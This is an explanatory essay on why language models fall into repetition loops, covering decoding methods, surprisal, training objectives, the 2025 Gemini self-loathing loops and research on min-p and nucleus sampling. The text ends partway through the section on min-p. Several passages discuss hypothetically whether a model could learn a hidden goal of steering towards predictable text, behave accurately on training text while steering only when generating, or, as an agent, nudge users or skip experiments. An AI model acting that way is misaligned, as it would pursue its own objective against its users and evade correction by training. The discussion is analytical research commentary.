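# What the remedies for repetitive text reveal about why language models repeat themselves

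## What happens when a language model repeats itself?

A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini write by running such a model repeatedly, one token at a time. Occasionally the output gets stuck repeating the same word, phrase or sentence. This is a repetition loop, the most conspicuous form of degeneration, which is researchers' term for generated text becoming repetitive, bland or incoherent. One possible explanation is that training a network to predict text gives it a preference for text that is easy to predict. Other explanations are more mundane. Engineers have spent years trying to eliminate loops by changing quite different parts of the system, and the successes and failures of these methods are evidence about which explanation is right.

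*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example. The researchers trained a model with 750 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on Wikitext-103, a collection of over 100 million words from Wikipedia. They then gave it the beginning of a passage about a lunar crater and continued the passage by taking the most probable next token every time. The model produced a passable sentence about the crater's age, followed by "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands." It then repeated that second sentence until the end of the excerpt. The sentence is grammatical and on topic, but once it had appeared, the most probable continuation was the same sentence again. Xu and colleagues find this puzzling because sentences that directly repeat the one before are very rare in human writing, and they put the figure for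 Wikitext-103 at 0.02%.

That model is small and old, but newer models can also repeat themselves. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B, a recent model with 27 billion parameters, repeated itself in two of ten attempts at one long task in Chinese. It did not repeat itself in a run of only three attempts, which suggests that a small test can easily miss the problem.

### The network and the decoder

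The network did not write the South Crater passage alone. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, explain the division of labour with the phrase "So long and thanks for". In their simplified vocabulary of four words, the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. This list is the next-token distribution, and it is the network's whole output. A separate procedure, the decoder, picks one token from the list and adds it to the text. The network then reads the lengthened text and produces a new distribution, the decoder picks again, and so on. (Engineers also use "decoder" for a common type of network, which is a different thing.)

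The network treats whatever the decoder picked as part of the text so far. If the decoder picks "your" where most people would write "all", the network computes every later distribution from text that includes "your". A loop requires the network to give the repeating token a good share of the probability at each step, and the decoder to pick it.

Decoders differ a great deal in what they pick. *How to generate text* (2020), a tutorial from Hugging Face, the company behind a popular library for running language models, gives an example small enough to check by hand. After the word "The", the network assigns probability 0.5 to "nice", 0.4 to "dog" and 0.1 to "car".

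Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, with no randomness, so it picks "nice", at 0.5, on every run. The most likely word after "The nice" is "woman", at 0.4, which gives "The nice woman" a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step and compares their total probabilities. If it keeps two, it retains "The dog" alongside "The nice" after the first step. The word "has" follows "The dog" with probability 0.9, so the probability of "The dog has" is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, higher than that of any other candidate. Greedy decoding misses this text because it discards "dog" at the first step. Beam search looks further ahead, but it still aims for the most probable text and isn't guaranteed to find it.

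Plain sampling picks a token at random, using exactly the probabilities the model gives. Over many runs, it picks "nice" 50% of the time, "dog" 40% and "car" 10%.

Temperature is a setting that changes the distribution before a token is drawn. The network gives each token a raw score, u, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(u). A temperature T divides every score first, so each probability becomes proportional to exp(u/T). This is the same as raising the original probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 become 0.25, 0.16 and 0.01, which rescale to 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. The most likely token gains probability at the expense of the others. A temperature of 2 makes the probabilities more even and raises "car" from 0.1 to 0.19. As the temperature falls towards 0,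 the probability of "nice" approaches 1, which is why "temperature 0" is another name for greedy decoding.

All these choices come from the same network and weights. Hugging Face also ran the decoders on GPT-2, a real model, with the prompt "I enjoy walking with my cute dog". Within 40 tokens, greedy decoding was repeating a sentence about perhaps never being able to walk with the dog again. Beam search with five candidates repeated itself in much the same way. Plain sampling produced a rambling passage about an unusual room and nights out with friends that didn't loop. One prompt and one draw prove little, but they show how much the text can depend on the decoder.

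### Measuring predictability

Testing the idea that a model might want predictable text requires a measure of predictability. The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a token with probability 0.1 has about 3.32 bits, and a token with probability 1 has 0 bits.

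Entropy is the average surprisal of the tokens in a distribution, weighted by their probabilities. For "nice", "dog" and "car", it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 1.36 bits. Entropy is fixed before the decoder picks a token, while surprisal depends on which token it picks, so a very uncertain distribution can still yield a token of fairly low surprisal.

| Token after "The" | Model's probability | Surprisal, in bits | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability at temperature 2 |
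|---|---|---|---|---|
| nice | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| dog | 0.40 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| car | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Entropy of the distribution, in bits | 1.36 | | 1.10 | 1.51 |

Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal of a text in bits, and it can be read as roughly the number of options at each step. The textbook's chapter *N-gram Language Models* illustrates it with a language of three words, red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text, equivalent to three equally likely options at every step. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each has a perplexity of only 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue", although the final "blue" has a surprisal of 3.32 bits.

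In a well-established loop, the next token is close to certain, so surprisal is near 0 at each step and perplexity is near 1. Greedy decoding, by definition, picks the token with the lowest surprisal at every step, whatever the network. Jurafsky and Martin give this as the reason greedy text is generic and often repetitive. Predictable output from a greedy decoder is therefore weak evidence about the network, even though it may seem to show a preference for repetition.

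### What training scores

A language model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of existing text, a stage called pretraining. At each position, the network reads the text so far and outputs a probability distribution over the next token. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the surprisal of the token that actually comes next. If that token is "car", the penalty for the network in the example above is 3.32 bits, even though "nice" would have had a lower penalty. At the next position, the program again supplies the real text instead of the network's own guess, a practice called teacher forcing. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average penalty.

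In pretraining, the model never continues from its own output and never receives a score for it. The text is already written, so the model can lower its penalty only by predicting that text better, not by making it easier to predict.

Jurafsky and Martin list three stages of training that follow pretraining in a modern chatbot. Instruction tuning is more next-token prediction, on instructions paired with good responses. Preference alignment trains the model towards responses that people, or another model, chose over alternatives. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model tries problems in mathematics or logic and is rewarded for correct answers. The last two stages can use text that a model generated, but they favour responses that are preferred or correct, and neither is designed to reward predictability.

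### Where the cause might lie

Researchers have looked for the cause of loops in several places. One is the decoder's rule for choosing tokens. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that searching for the most probable text is the wrong aim for open-ended writing, and they measured far more repetition in greedy output than in human text. Another is the model's learned probabilities, which may be too high for repeated text whatever decoder is used. Hugging Face ends its tutorial by citing evidence that the way models are trained causes the repetition. A narrower explanation is copying inside the network. Xu and colleagues propose that the model has learned a shortcut of reusing whatever followed the same words last time, so each repeat makes the next more probable. The training data could also be responsible, if it is itself repetitive.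 Finally, the model may have a goal, meaning that it shifts probability towards certain tokens because they make the later text easier to predict.

Several of these explanations could be true together, and they are hard to separate. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, reviews the dispute between those who blame the data and those who blame the trained network. The best evidence on the data side comes from Li and colleagues, who in 2023 trained GPT-2 models on text sorted by how repetitive it was and found that repetition in the output followed repetition in the training text. Vera Zúñiga ran a simpler test on 17 models that were already trained. Starting from 96 random pairs of tokens, the test showed each model only the latest two tokens, took the most probable next one, and continued until the path settled or clearly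 would not. Some paths end in the smallest possible loop, a token that leads only to itself. Pythia-160M ended that way from 43% of the starts and GPT-Neo-125M from 5%, although the two are similar in size and were trained on the same collection of text. In larger versions of both models, the token that the paths reached most often was a line break, which the Pythia models kept repeating while the GPT-Neo models went on to other tokens.

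Something besides the data and the size of the model must account for that difference, and Vera Zúñiga does not claim to know what. The test is also very different from ordinary writing. When the models could see sixteen tokens, the effect disappeared in four of the six that Vera Zúñiga checked, and nobody has shown that the measure predicts repetition in generated text. The paper itself notes that the test cannot overturn the training experiments of Li and colleagues. Neither side of this dispute refers to a goal, which suggests that specialists have not felt a need for the idea but does not refute it.

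A preference for predictable text would still be the most important explanation if it were real. An engineer can fix a fault in the decoder's rule by changing a setting, but a preference would be in the weights and would remain wherever the model was used. Companies now use models as agents that run programs, open files and decide what to look at next. An agent with this preference might act to make its input more predictable, for example by steering a user towards stock questions or skipping an experiment whose result it could not foresee. These cases are imagined, but they are why it matters whether the repeated crater sentence is a symptom of such a preference.

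### Gemini's self-loathing loops

People readily take repetition as a sign of a mind, especially when the repeated words are about feelings. In the summer of 2025, users of Gemini, Google's chatbot, began posting sessions in which it failed at a task and then berated itself. Business Insider's *Google says it's working on a fix for Gemini's self-loathing* (2025) quotes one from July in which Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, then to its family, its species, the planet and eventually "all possible and impossible universes". According to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic*, the words "I am a disgrace" then followed 86 times. In a June post reproduced in TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing*, someone wrote that Gemini was "torturing itself" and brought up the welfare of AI systems, perhaps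 in jest. On August 7 Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, replied to one of these posts that it was "an annoying infinite looping bug" and that the company was working on a fix, according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself*.

Kilpatrick's explanation accounts for the 86 repetitions better than for the words repeated. A loop can form around almost any sentence, and the loop about the northern highlands is no evidence that Xu and colleagues' model cared about them. Looping alone therefore doesn't explain why Gemini repeated self-reproach. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) deliberately looked for such language in *Gemma Needs Help*. They gave nine models tasks that included unsolvable number puzzles, rejected the answers over several turns, and had another model rate the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. They sampled at temperature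 1 throughout, so greedy decoding played no part. After eight turns, more than 70% of the conversations with the largest Gemma model, from Google's openly released family, rated 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemini 2.5 Flash also produced elaborate self-criticism, but without Gemma's incoherent breakdowns.

Soligo and colleagues then compared models before and after the later stages of training. They took replies by Gemma that had turned emotional, cut them off while the tone was still neutral, and had each model continue them. Strong frustration appeared in 2% of the continuations by the Gemma model that had only been pretrained, and in 6% of those by the finished one. The finished versions of two rival models, Qwen and OLMo, showed none. Much of Gemma's despairing vocabulary therefore seems to come from training after next-token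 prediction, and it appears whether or not the text is looping. They could not run the same comparison on Gemini because Google has not released its weights, so the source of its wording remains uncertain.

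## What would a preference for predictable text look like?

A language model with a preference for predictable text would steer, which means giving some tokens too much probability because text that is easy to predict tends to follow them. Steering could lower the model's average surprisal, but so could predicting a given text more accurately, which would not be a preference. A weather forecaster could similarly improve a poor record by moving to a desert where every day is much like the last, or by studying the weather more closely. The pseudonymous researcher janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, counts the failure to separate accuracy from steering among the most common confusions about language models.

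### A formula for steering

Let p(token) be the accurate prediction, meaning the probability that the token really does come next in the kind of text the model learned from. A model that preferred predictable text would output a different distribution, q:

q(token) ∝ p(token) × exp(−b × S)

Here S is the expected surprisal, in bits, of the text that would follow the token, and b is the strength of the preference. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the probabilities. If b is 0, q is the same as p. If b is 0.1, each extra bit of expected surprisal reduces a token's weight by about 10%. S has to cover a fixed number of tokens, because otherwise a model could lower it by ending the text.

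Suppose that a text can continue in two ways. Branch A has a probability of 0.1 and leads to fully predictable text, such as a legal notice the model has memorised. Branch B has a probability of 0.9 and leads to 30 bits of surprisal, for example ten tokens with 3 bits each. With b = 0.1, the preference leaves A's weight at 0.1 and shrinks B's to 0.9 × exp(−3), or about 0.045. Rescaling gives q(A) = 0.1 / 0.145, or about 0.69, so A becomes the more likely branch.

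On real training text, this preference makes the model's predictions worse. The text still takes branch A only one time in ten. An accurate model has an average surprisal of 0.47 bits at the fork, while the model with the preference has 1.58, about 1.1 bits more. The preference doesn't reduce surprisal after the fork, because the later text already exists and is the difficult kind nine times out of ten. The preference affects later text only when the model generates it. The expected surprisal after the fork then drops from 27 bits (0.9 × 30) to 9.3.

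| Strength b, per bit | q(A) | Extra surprisal at the fork, on real text | Later surprisal, on real text | Later surprisal, in the model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.006 | 27 | 26.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 27 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 1.11 | 27 | 9.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 4.50 | 27 | 0.7 |

A weak preference with b = 0.01 raises the loss by only 0.006 bits, so training would discourage it only slightly, and nobody would notice it in the average loss. But it would also have very little effect. A preference strong enough to make ordinary prose loop would raise the loss on real text much more, and training would discourage it more strongly.

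### A decoder can steer too

Lowering the temperature has the opposite effect on branch A. At a temperature of 0.5, A falls from 0.10 to 0.01, because temperature acts only on the probabilities at the fork, and lowering it makes rare options there rarer. A different kind of decoder takes later text into account. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) raises the probability of every complete text to a power α greater than 1 and then rescales, which shifts probability from unlikely texts to likely ones.

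In their example, the opening token "a" leads to one text with probability 0.40, and the opening token "b" leads to two texts with probability 0.25 each. These add up to 0.90 instead of 1, a slip that doesn't affect the comparison. Setting α = 2 squares each text's probability before adding, which favors "a": its weight is 0.40², or 0.16, while the weight of "b" is 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.125. The equivalent temperature, 0.5, adds before squaring, which favors "b" because its weight rises to 0.50², or 0.25, while "a" stays at 0.16. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives a similar two-token case, in which the token with uncertain continuations has a probability of 0.213 when the power applies to whole texts and 0.308 when temperature applies to single tokens.

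This method is closely connected to the formula for q. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that a token's weight under the method is its low-temperature weight multiplied by a factor that depends on how probable the later text is. If all the continuations of a token are equally likely, that factor is exactly exp(−b × S), where b = 0.69 × (α − 1). With α = 2, branch A would become almost certain.

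Karan and Du wanted better reasoning, not more predictable prose, and on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 their sampler came close to the results of reinforcement learning without any training. But a decoder that looks ahead can by itself produce text with every sign of steering toward predictable text, even though the network's own predictions are accurate. A fair test of the network therefore has to use its probabilities directly, or text produced by plain sampling.

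### Why human text gives no reward for steering

AI safety researchers use the word "myopia" for several ways a system might fail to look ahead, and janus distinguishes three of them. A system is cognitively myopic if it never considers the future. Language models are not, because considering the future helps them predict the next word. To predict the next move in a chess game, for example, it helps to work out how the opponent might reply. In the discussion of *Steering Behaviour* (2022), a post by Evan R. Murphy and a co-author, the commenter gwern tested a simpler case from English grammar on GPT-3. After a description of an orange predator from India, GPT-3 favoured "a" over "an" as the next word, which makes sense only if the model had some idea that "tiger" was coming. The choice of article depends on a word that hasn't been written yet, but the model is still just predicting the article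 accurately.

Value myopia means that only the accuracy of the next prediction counts. Pretraining doesn't produce this either, because a transformer, the usual type of language model, stores intermediate results at each position and looks them up at later positions through a mechanism called attention. Training therefore adjusts the calculations at one position to reduce the penalties at later positions as well. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is very probably "is" and the location doesn't help predict it.

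Consequence-blindness is the kind of myopia that matters for steering. A consequence-blind system chooses without regard to how its choices affect the future. janus argues that pretraining encourages this because the human text is already fixed, whatever the model predicts. Pretraining can therefore reward a model for thinking about later tokens without rewarding it for making them easier to predict.

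Caspar Oesterheld reduced the argument to a toy model in a comment on janus's post. Each training example consists of a starting text x and two items that follow it, z1 and z2. A shared part of the network, f, processes x. One output part, g1, uses the result to predict z1, and another, g2, uses the same result and z1 to predict z2. During training, g2 receives the true z1, not g1's guess, just as teacher forcing supplies the real text in pretraining.

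Suppose that z1 is either 0 or 1, that z2 is always 0 when z1 is 0, and that z2 is complicated when z1 is 1. A network that steered towards predictable text would have g1 favour 0. But training adjusts g1 only to reduce errors on z1, and favouring 0 would increase them. Errors on both z1 and z2 adjust the shared part, f. If f is too small to serve both predictions well, it will lose some accuracy on z1 to gain accuracy on z2. David Krueger asked whether a network of unlimited capacity would make the same trade-off, and Oesterheld replied that it would not.

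Even if f has limited capacity, training does not reward it for pushing g1 towards 0, because g1's guess never reaches g2. Oesterheld notes that this depends on the training set-up. If training fed g1's guess into g2 and adjusted f to reduce the resulting error, distorting the guess could help. The toy model therefore shows that pretraining gives no reward for steering, because the later prediction always starts from real text.

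Another commenter on *Steering Behaviour* reached a similar conclusion from the scoring rule. Surprisal is a proper loss, meaning that the true probabilities give the lowest average penalty. A model that outputs the true probabilities at every position also has the lowest possible total over the whole text. It can't improve that total by doing worse on one token, so a perfect predictor faces no trade-off between accuracy now and accuracy later. Real models have limited capacity, which does force compromises, but these concern what to compute.

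### Preparing for later tokens

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured how large those compromises are. Earlier researchers had found that the network's internal state contains information about tokens further ahead. Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. In pre-caching, the network calculates something because it will help later, even though it is useless for the current prediction. In the breadcrumbs explanation, what the network calculates for the current prediction happens to be useful later too.

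To tell these apart, they trained some models normally and others myopically. In myopic training, a penalty at a later position cannot adjust the calculations at earlier positions, so training does not reward pre-caching. If the myopic models do much worse, pre-caching must matter.

The first experiment used an artificial task to test whether transformers can learn to pre-cache at all. Most of the answers were simple, but some required applying a complicated function to each of the previous ten inputs and adding the results, which a small network can hardly do all at once. In one version, normal training brought the error down to 0.003, while myopic training left it at 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Normally trained networks had learned to calculate the function for each input as it arrived, before it was clear whether the result would be needed.

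On ordinary language the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million short sequences. The average loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a network that couldn't use earlier tokens. They also trained a network that took its stored results from the normal model and could use all its own computation to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens raised the normal model's loss by only about 0.02. Breadcrumbs seem to explain most of what happens in a small model. In the Pythia family, which they tested up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with size, so larger models apparently do more pre-caching.

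Pre-caching lowers the surprisal of later tokens that somebody has already written, and helps most when those tokens are hard, whereas steering would change which tokens came later. The two are easy to confuse because a network that pre-caches may also predict the current token slightly less well. The myopic GPT-2 did beat the normal one at the beginning of a sequence, where there was little past to draw on, but both networks read the same text. In the formula, a network could pre-cache at every position and still have b = 0.

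### When the model's own text enters training

The argument about human text weakens once a model's output affects what it learns from. Much new text now comes from language models, and some of it ends up in training data. janus points out that the correct prediction may then be partly a prediction about the model itself, and doesn't claim to know what follows from that.

Suppose a model with b = 0.1 writes a large collection of text, taking branch A 69% of the time, and developers train a new model on it. For the new model, 0.69 is the accurate probability of A, so it will produce the same predictable text as its predecessor without any penalty in training or any preference of its own. A model could therefore inherit an excess of easy text from an earlier model.

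Reinforcement learning removes the barrier more directly. The model writes a complete response, and the reward for that response adjusts the probability of every token in it. A token can gain probability because of what came after it, which never happens in next-token prediction on fixed text. Murphy and the co-author therefore expected training on whole responses to give models an incentive to anticipate later tokens. A commenter added that the network already computes features relevant to later text, so reinforcement learning would only have to train the model to use them.

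Predictability might help a model earn ordinary rewards, even though those rewards are not designed to favour it. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Predicting vs. Acting* that a model that has to write a long, coherent answer benefits from knowing roughly what it will write next, just as planning is easier when surprises are unlikely. They studied models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference alignment. (They are not the Li and colleagues who sorted training text by how repetitive it was.)

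When processing their own output, these models gave the most probable token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models, which had only been pretrained. The trained models were also worse than the base models at predicting human text, including conversations with chat assistants. Li and colleagues generated 100 responses to each of 80 prompts and found that many responses to the same prompt shared long, identical phrases in the same order. They suggest that these phrases act as an outline, giving the model fixed points to aim for. A trained model was still more confident about its own text when they adjusted the sampling to make its output about as diverse as a base model's, so the effect isn't only a lack of variety.

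A model with a positive b would have the same profile, with higher surprisal on human text and lower surprisal on its own, but so would a model that had only learned to write in a narrow style. Training that rewards a particular way of answering makes its phrases more probable and other text less probable, whether or not anything predictable follows. Li and colleagues didn't test whether phrases gained probability because of what came after them. They also discarded unlikely tokens when sampling, which makes any model's output more predictable. Their results are a good reason not to extend the argument about pretraining to finished chatbots, but they don't show that chatbots steer toward predictable text.

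### Could a predictor learn a goal anyway?

A trained network might steer even if training never rewarded it for steering. In 2020 John Maxwell argued that a model trained only on next-token prediction might learn to search through possible continuations internally. He gave the example of a comic poem about cheese, written in rhyming couplets, whose next line begins "Cheddar is". The obvious next word is "orange", but almost nothing rhymes with it. If the model ran something like beam search internally, it would find that "marigold" offers more ways to complete the couplet. It would then give "marigold" more probability, and if that was the poet's word, the model's penalty would fall. Chess problems in the training data could encourage search in the same way. Maxwell worried that a network that had learned to search might also use this ability for other things, including making plans.

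Some replies questioned whether search would help much. Writers usually try to tell readers something they couldn't have guessed, so the continuation a model imagined would soon diverge from the author's real one. Others pointed out that an optimal next-token predictor already takes all possible continuations into account, so searching through them would add nothing. Maxwell answered that real networks are not optimal, and that search might be one way they improve. Another suggestion was that models look ahead without searching, by using concepts that cover many words at once, such as the overall shape of a sentence.

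Maxwell may well be right about imperfect networks, but "marigold" is still a case of accurate prediction. Poets think about rhymes before they choose a word, so an accurate model of poets should expect words that rhyme easily. The model would have a preference of its own only if it gave "marigold" a higher probability than poets' choices justify.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general reason for doubt. It distinguishes between what a system has been shaped to do and what, if anything, the system is itself trying to achieve. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer chose a shape that does so, but the cap has no goal. The paper reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented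 inside it. Training can produce such a network, and its objective may differ from the one used to train it.

Their example is an agent that learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door is red. It might learn to go to doors or to go to red things, and we couldn't tell which from its behavior in those mazes. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, an agent that learned to go to red things would go to those objects instead of the doors.

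The strongest case for the hypothesis is that a network could in principle have learned to keep surprisal low rather than to predict accurately, and pretraining would not have exposed the difference. Pretraining uses fixed text, on which a model can keep surprisal low only by predicting accurately. When it writes its own text, it can also do so by producing a loop.

But if the network also shifted its probabilities on training text to pursue this goal, its predictions there would get worse, as the table shows, and training would tend to remove the habit. To keep the habit, it would have to predict human text accurately and steer only when generating, which requires some way of telling the two situations apart. janus reports that larger models often recognize their own output, because generated text drifts away from the kind they were trained on. One reader, Matt Goldenberg, doubted this and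 asked for examples. Another had seen the same thing but could not share the outputs. Small, old models also loop, though, and the model that wrote the crater passage seems unlikely to have learned anything so elaborate.

Hubinger and colleagues caution against inferring goals from behaviour, because any system can be described as pursuing some objective. Even a bottle cap could be said to have the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A model whose probabilities matched the formula for q would be steering, but the match wouldn't show that it was searching internally for predictable text. It could have learned a set of habits with the same overall effect.

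### What would count as evidence

If a model's probabilities are accurate, text it generates by plain sampling should be, on average, about as surprising to it as human text is. The formula predicts that a model with a preference would produce too much low-entropy text even under plain sampling, as in the last column of the table. Explanations based on decoders do not predict this excess. Researchers have measured the entropy of generated text in enough detail to check for it. Finding an excess would not prove a preference, since a narrow style or training on another model's output could also cause it. If there is no excess, any preference must be very weak.

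The other, more specific prediction is that rare tokens should gain probability when easy text follows them. *Steering Behaviour* includes an imaginary test of this. Suppose that the word "this" occurs 10,000 times in the training data. It is followed 9,999 times by an ordinary English word and once by a strange string of symbols, after which the letter "a" repeats over and over. An accurate model gives the strange string a probability of 1 in 10,000. If 100 tokens of ordinary English carry about 300 bits of surprisal, a model with b = 0.1 that looked 100 tokens ahead would choose the strange string almost every time. Such a model would be unusable, so a real preference would have to be much weaker or cover far fewer tokens.

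Even with a weaker preference, the formula implies that the logarithm of q/p should fall linearly, with slope −b, as the expected surprisal of the later text rises. Someone with access to the training data could test this by comparing tokens that are equally rare but lead to more or less predictable text. Low temperature would lower the probability of all these tokens, and a general tendency to overestimate rare tokens would raise it. Only steering would favour the ones that lead to predictable text. The comparison would have to exclude tokens already in the passage, because copying would also raise their probability.

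Finding suitable cases is difficult in practice because somebody has to search an enormous collection of text, as Murphy and the co-author acknowledge. It may be easier to test a model's behaviour directly, with something like the "unit tests" for hidden incentives that *Testing for Consequence Blindness in LLMs* (2023) describes.

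## Does the repetition survive when words are drawn at random?

Repetition almost disappears when words are drawn at random from a model that has only been pretrained. Holtzman and colleagues measured this in 2019 with GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters. They had the model continue openings of up to 40 tokens, taken from web documents outside its training set, for at most 200 tokens each. They compared several decoders using 5,000 generated passages, and counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with three or more consecutive copies of a phrase at least two tokens long.

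| Decoder | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity | Average surprisal, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 | 3.6 |
| Greedy | 73.66% | 1.50 | 0.6 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 | 0.6 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 | 4.5 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 | 3.4 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.28% | 13.82 | 3.8 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 | 2.8 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 | 1.8 |
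| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 | 3.7 |

All the decoding methods used the same model weights. Greedy decoding ended in a loop almost three times out of four, while plain sampling did so in 0.22% of passages, compared with 0.28% for human writers. Out of 5,000 passages, that is 11 against 14, a difference too small to be meaningful. Randomness also helped beam search, where sampling the candidates cut the rate from 28.94% to 0.32%.

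The measure is strict. It misses passages that make the same point four times in different words, and loops that end before the text does. It also makes wide beam searches look better than they are, because they tend to end the text early, which leaves less room for a loop.

The perplexities test the preference for predictable text more directly. GPT-2's plainly sampled text was less predictable under the model than human text, at 4.5 bits per token against 3.6, whereas a preference for predictable text should have made it more predictable. Holtzman and colleagues blame what they call the unreliable tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that each get a tiny probability but together get too much. Sooner or later plain sampling picks one of these tokens, the network continues from an odd context, and the text becomes harder to follow. One of their samples describes a made-up bird called the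 "umidauda".

### What nucleus sampling repaired

Plain sampling had already removed the loops from all but 11 passages. Nucleus sampling, which the paper introduces, left loops in slightly more (18), but it fixed the incoherence that plain sampling causes.

Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, works by truncation, which means removing some tokens from the distribution before drawing one. Suppose that after "She opened the" a network gives "door" a probability of 0.40, "box" 0.25, "letter" 0.15 and "window" 0.10, and spreads the last 0.10 over thousands of other tokens, from "umbrella" down to nonsense. With p = 0.9, nucleus sampling starts at the most probable token and adds up probabilities until the total reaches 0.9. That happens at "window", so it keeps the first four tokens and discards the rest. It then divides the four remaining probabilities by 0.9 so that they add up to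 1 again, which gives 0.44, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.11, and draws from those.

Top-k sampling is older and simpler. It keeps a fixed number of tokens, k, whatever their probabilities. With k = 2, it would keep "door" and "box" here, with probabilities rescaled to 0.62 and 0.38, and drop two good words.

No fixed number of candidate tokens suits every position. After "Once upon a", a network might give "time" a probability of 0.95. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 then keeps only "time", while top-k with k = 40 also keeps 39 other tokens, nearly all of them wrong. Forty is too few where hundreds of nouns would fit. Holtzman and colleagues found that the nucleus usually held between one token and a thousand.

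They also scored the decoders on HUSE, which measures how hard it is to tell a model's text from human text, given people's ratings of how typical each passage is and the probability the model assigns to it. Plain sampling scored 0.67, top-k with k = 640 scored 0.94, and nucleus sampling scored 0.97, where higher is better. The top-k and nucleus scores are for modified decoders, with 10% of the model's original distribution mixed back in. Truncated decoders give most tokens no probability at all, so they would otherwise have scored close to zero.

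### Truncating too tightly brings the loops back

With top-k sampling at k = 40 and a temperature of 0.7, a common setting at the time, 8.86% of 5,000 passages fell into loops, even though the decoder was still choosing words at random. Holtzman and colleagues say that every random method has this problem when its settings are too restrictive, because it starts to behave like greedy decoding.

Suppose the text has fallen into a loop, and at each step the network gives the repeating token a probability of 0.95. Plain sampling has a 5% chance of leaving the loop at each step, so the chance of staying in it for 100 tokens is 0.95 to the power 100, or about 0.6%. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 removes every alternative, because the repeating token's probability alone exceeds 0.9. The text therefore can't leave the loop unless that probability falls below 0.9.

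Escaping from loops can't be the only reason plain sampling repeats so rarely. If the probability of the repeating token climbed to 0.999, a loop would survive 100 tokens about 90% of the time. Plain sampling must therefore also start very few loops. Its low rate of repetition is compatible with a network that assigns far too much probability to repetition once it has begun.

In *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) tracked the effect over longer texts. They used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and averaged ten samples of 900 tokens for each setting. When k or p was small, surprisal fell as the text went on and repetition increased, which they call the boredom trap. When k or p was large, surprisal rose until the text became incoherent, which they call the confusion trap. At settings in between, surprisal stayed roughly level, as it does in human text.

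Their examples continue a passage about the mathematicians Claude Shannon and Alan Turing. With p = 0.4, one sample settled into repeating a sentence about Turing's work on a cipher, and its average surprisal was 1.47 bits. With p = 1, which is plain sampling, the text moved on to extraterrestrial intelligence and the Birmingham City Police, with an average surprisal of 6.34 bits. The real continuation averaged about 5.3 bits.

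They also plotted repetition against surprisal and found that top-k, nucleus sampling and different temperatures all fell on one curve. For this model, repeated sentences nearly vanished once the average surprisal passed about 2.5 bits. Their own decoder, Mirostat, uses this relationship by setting a target surprisal. After each token, it lowers k if the token was more surprising than the target and raises k if it was less surprising.

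The same trained network drifted towards predictable text or away from it depending on a sampling setting chosen by the user. A drift towards predictability in text generated with truncated sampling is therefore weak evidence about the network's own tendencies.

### Min-p sampling and the dispute about it

The best-known recent truncation rule is min-p, which Nguyen and colleagues proposed in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) as a way to run models at high temperatures without producing nonsense. It discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, so the cut-off is stricter when the network is more confident. With a fraction of 0.1, the cut-off after "She opened the" is 0.04, a tenth of the probability of "door". After "Once upon a" it is 0.095, which again leaves only "time".

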